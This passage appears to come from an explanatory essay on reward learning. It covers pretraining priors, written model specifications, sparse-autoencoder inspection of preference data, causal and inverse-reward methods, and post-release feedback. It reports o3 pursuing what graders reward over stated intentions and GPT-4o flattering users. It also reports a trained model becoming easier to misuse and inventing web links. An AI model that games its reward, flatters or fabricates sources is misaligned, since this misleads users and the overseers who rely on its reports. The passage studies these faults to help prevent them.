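Caution limits what a system can do, and better assumptions could reduce the need for it. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want from doctors, porters and programmers. If a reward for accuracy and a reward for citing sources fit the comparisons equally well, that background could make the accuracy reward a hundred times as probable as the other, which would settle a question that no number of similar comparisons could.

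Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on votes from a mathematics forum, and it predicted general preferences as well as one trained on all of StackExchange. The model can't have learned everything people value outside mathematics from those votes, so it probably learned much of that in pretraining.

The main objection is that a model can represent an intention accurately without pursuing it. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested had read documents saying what OpenAI's leadership wanted, but it mostly did what the same documents said graders reward.

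Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment supports the same conclusion. They also trained an assistant to predict what a builder would do next, much as pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. This assistant saved the simulated builder about 2% of its actions, compared with 27% for the assistant trained to pursue the hidden goal. The researchers made the predictor act only when it was confident, and it had learned only about Minecraft houses, so the gap may be smaller for a large language model.

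Both sides can be right, because the effect of the knowledge depends on where it enters training. Reinforcement learning pushes the system towards the intention if the knowledge affects the scores. If the knowledge is only in the policy's network, reinforcement learning pushes towards whatever earns a high score, and the knowledge may just help the policy predict the grader.

One way to make scores reflect an intention is to write it down. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, publicly describes how the company's models should behave. A grader or labeller can apply a written rule that being accurate matters more than seeming accurate. Scores given under that rule would separate two rewards that fit 10,000 comparisons equally well. The rule also gives testers a standard that doesn't depend on users' ratings.

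But a specification is like Alice's reward function, because its writers had certain situations in mind and someone has to interpret it in others. Inverse reward design would treat the text as evidence of what the writers meant, and a good grader would do the same. The text also has no effect on the system unless training and testing enforce it. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update that flattered people.

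### Inspecting the data and the reward

Developers can also look for unwanted patterns in the data before training begins. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which a person can name. They compared how active each group of related features was in preferred and rejected responses, both across the dataset and for particular kinds of prompt.

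The differences were used to predict what a model would learn. After a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on the data, the dataset-wide predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the model's features changed. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The inspection revealed problems that an overall accuracy score would have hidden. Dolci rewards complying with some unsafe requests, and the trained model did become easier to misuse. Dolci also rewards agreeing with users' speculation about physics and adding web links to answers on sensitive subjects, and those links were almost always invented.

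An unwanted pattern is easier to find than to remove. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the unwanted feature's score from the reward. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Among the narrower habits, only invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. Agreement about physics was hard to separate from agreement in general, which the model had learned before this stage of training. Reducing one style of formatting also tended to reduce others.

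Inspection can't reveal which patterns people intended to reward. If accuracy and citations always occur together, both will stand out in the preferred answers, so people can at least see that they still need to decide which one to reward.

Causal methods are meant to make this separation automatically. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts. The score depends only on the part meant to hold the true causes of people's preferences. Training removes anything that predicts those preferences from the other part, leaving it to hold irrelevant detail. The researchers report that the resulting reward models were more accurate and less sensitive to length and flattery.

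However, the method uses the same labels to learn what is causal. If flattering answers win more often, flattery predicts the labels, so training tends to remove it from the part meant to hold irrelevant detail. The method also cannot separate accuracy from citations if the two always occur together.

Researchers can also infer a reward from the finished model by inverting the formula for penalised training. If training made a flattering answer three times as likely and a frank answer to the same prompt half as likely, the reward favoured flattery by τ ln(3/0.5), or about 1.8τ. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) recover such differences without access to the original reward by training a network to distinguish a model's responses after training from those before it. They then break the reconstructed reward into features and look for ones that are unusually active in known examples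 of exploitation.

The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the original rewards, and models trained on them were nearly indistinguishable from the original models in head-to-head comparisons. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can lead to the same policy, and say that they need only one that explains the change in behaviour. One such reward is enough to find a habit such as long-windedness, but not to predict what the model would do in a changed environment. The method also needs some examples of the fault, so it is better at explaining known problems than at finding new ones.

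### Learning after release

Unlike any fixed dataset, feedback collected after release covers what the system really does. If a policy starts producing an odd format that the reward model overrates, people see the format and can label it. Cursor corrected its coding model this way when the model stopped making edits. This works well for errors that are frequent, visible, quick to appear and easy to undo.

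Developers find rare and serious errors only after those errors have hurt people. Suppose a medical assistant gives dangerous advice once in a million uses, one affected person in ten reports it, and the developers need three reports to recognise a pattern. On average, 30 people will have received the advice by then.

Some errors produce no complaints. Users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, and a labeller who can't see a hidden error message won't report it. Their feedback may even reward the fault.

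Delayed harm is a problem even when everyone reports it. Suppose a system gives advice that harms one user in 10,000, the harm takes 30 days to appear, and a million people use the system each day. About 3,000 people will have received the bad advice before the first harm appears. Releasing the system to 1% of users would reduce that to about 30, but only if the developers wait 30 days before expanding. A company that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, would release 144 versions in that time.
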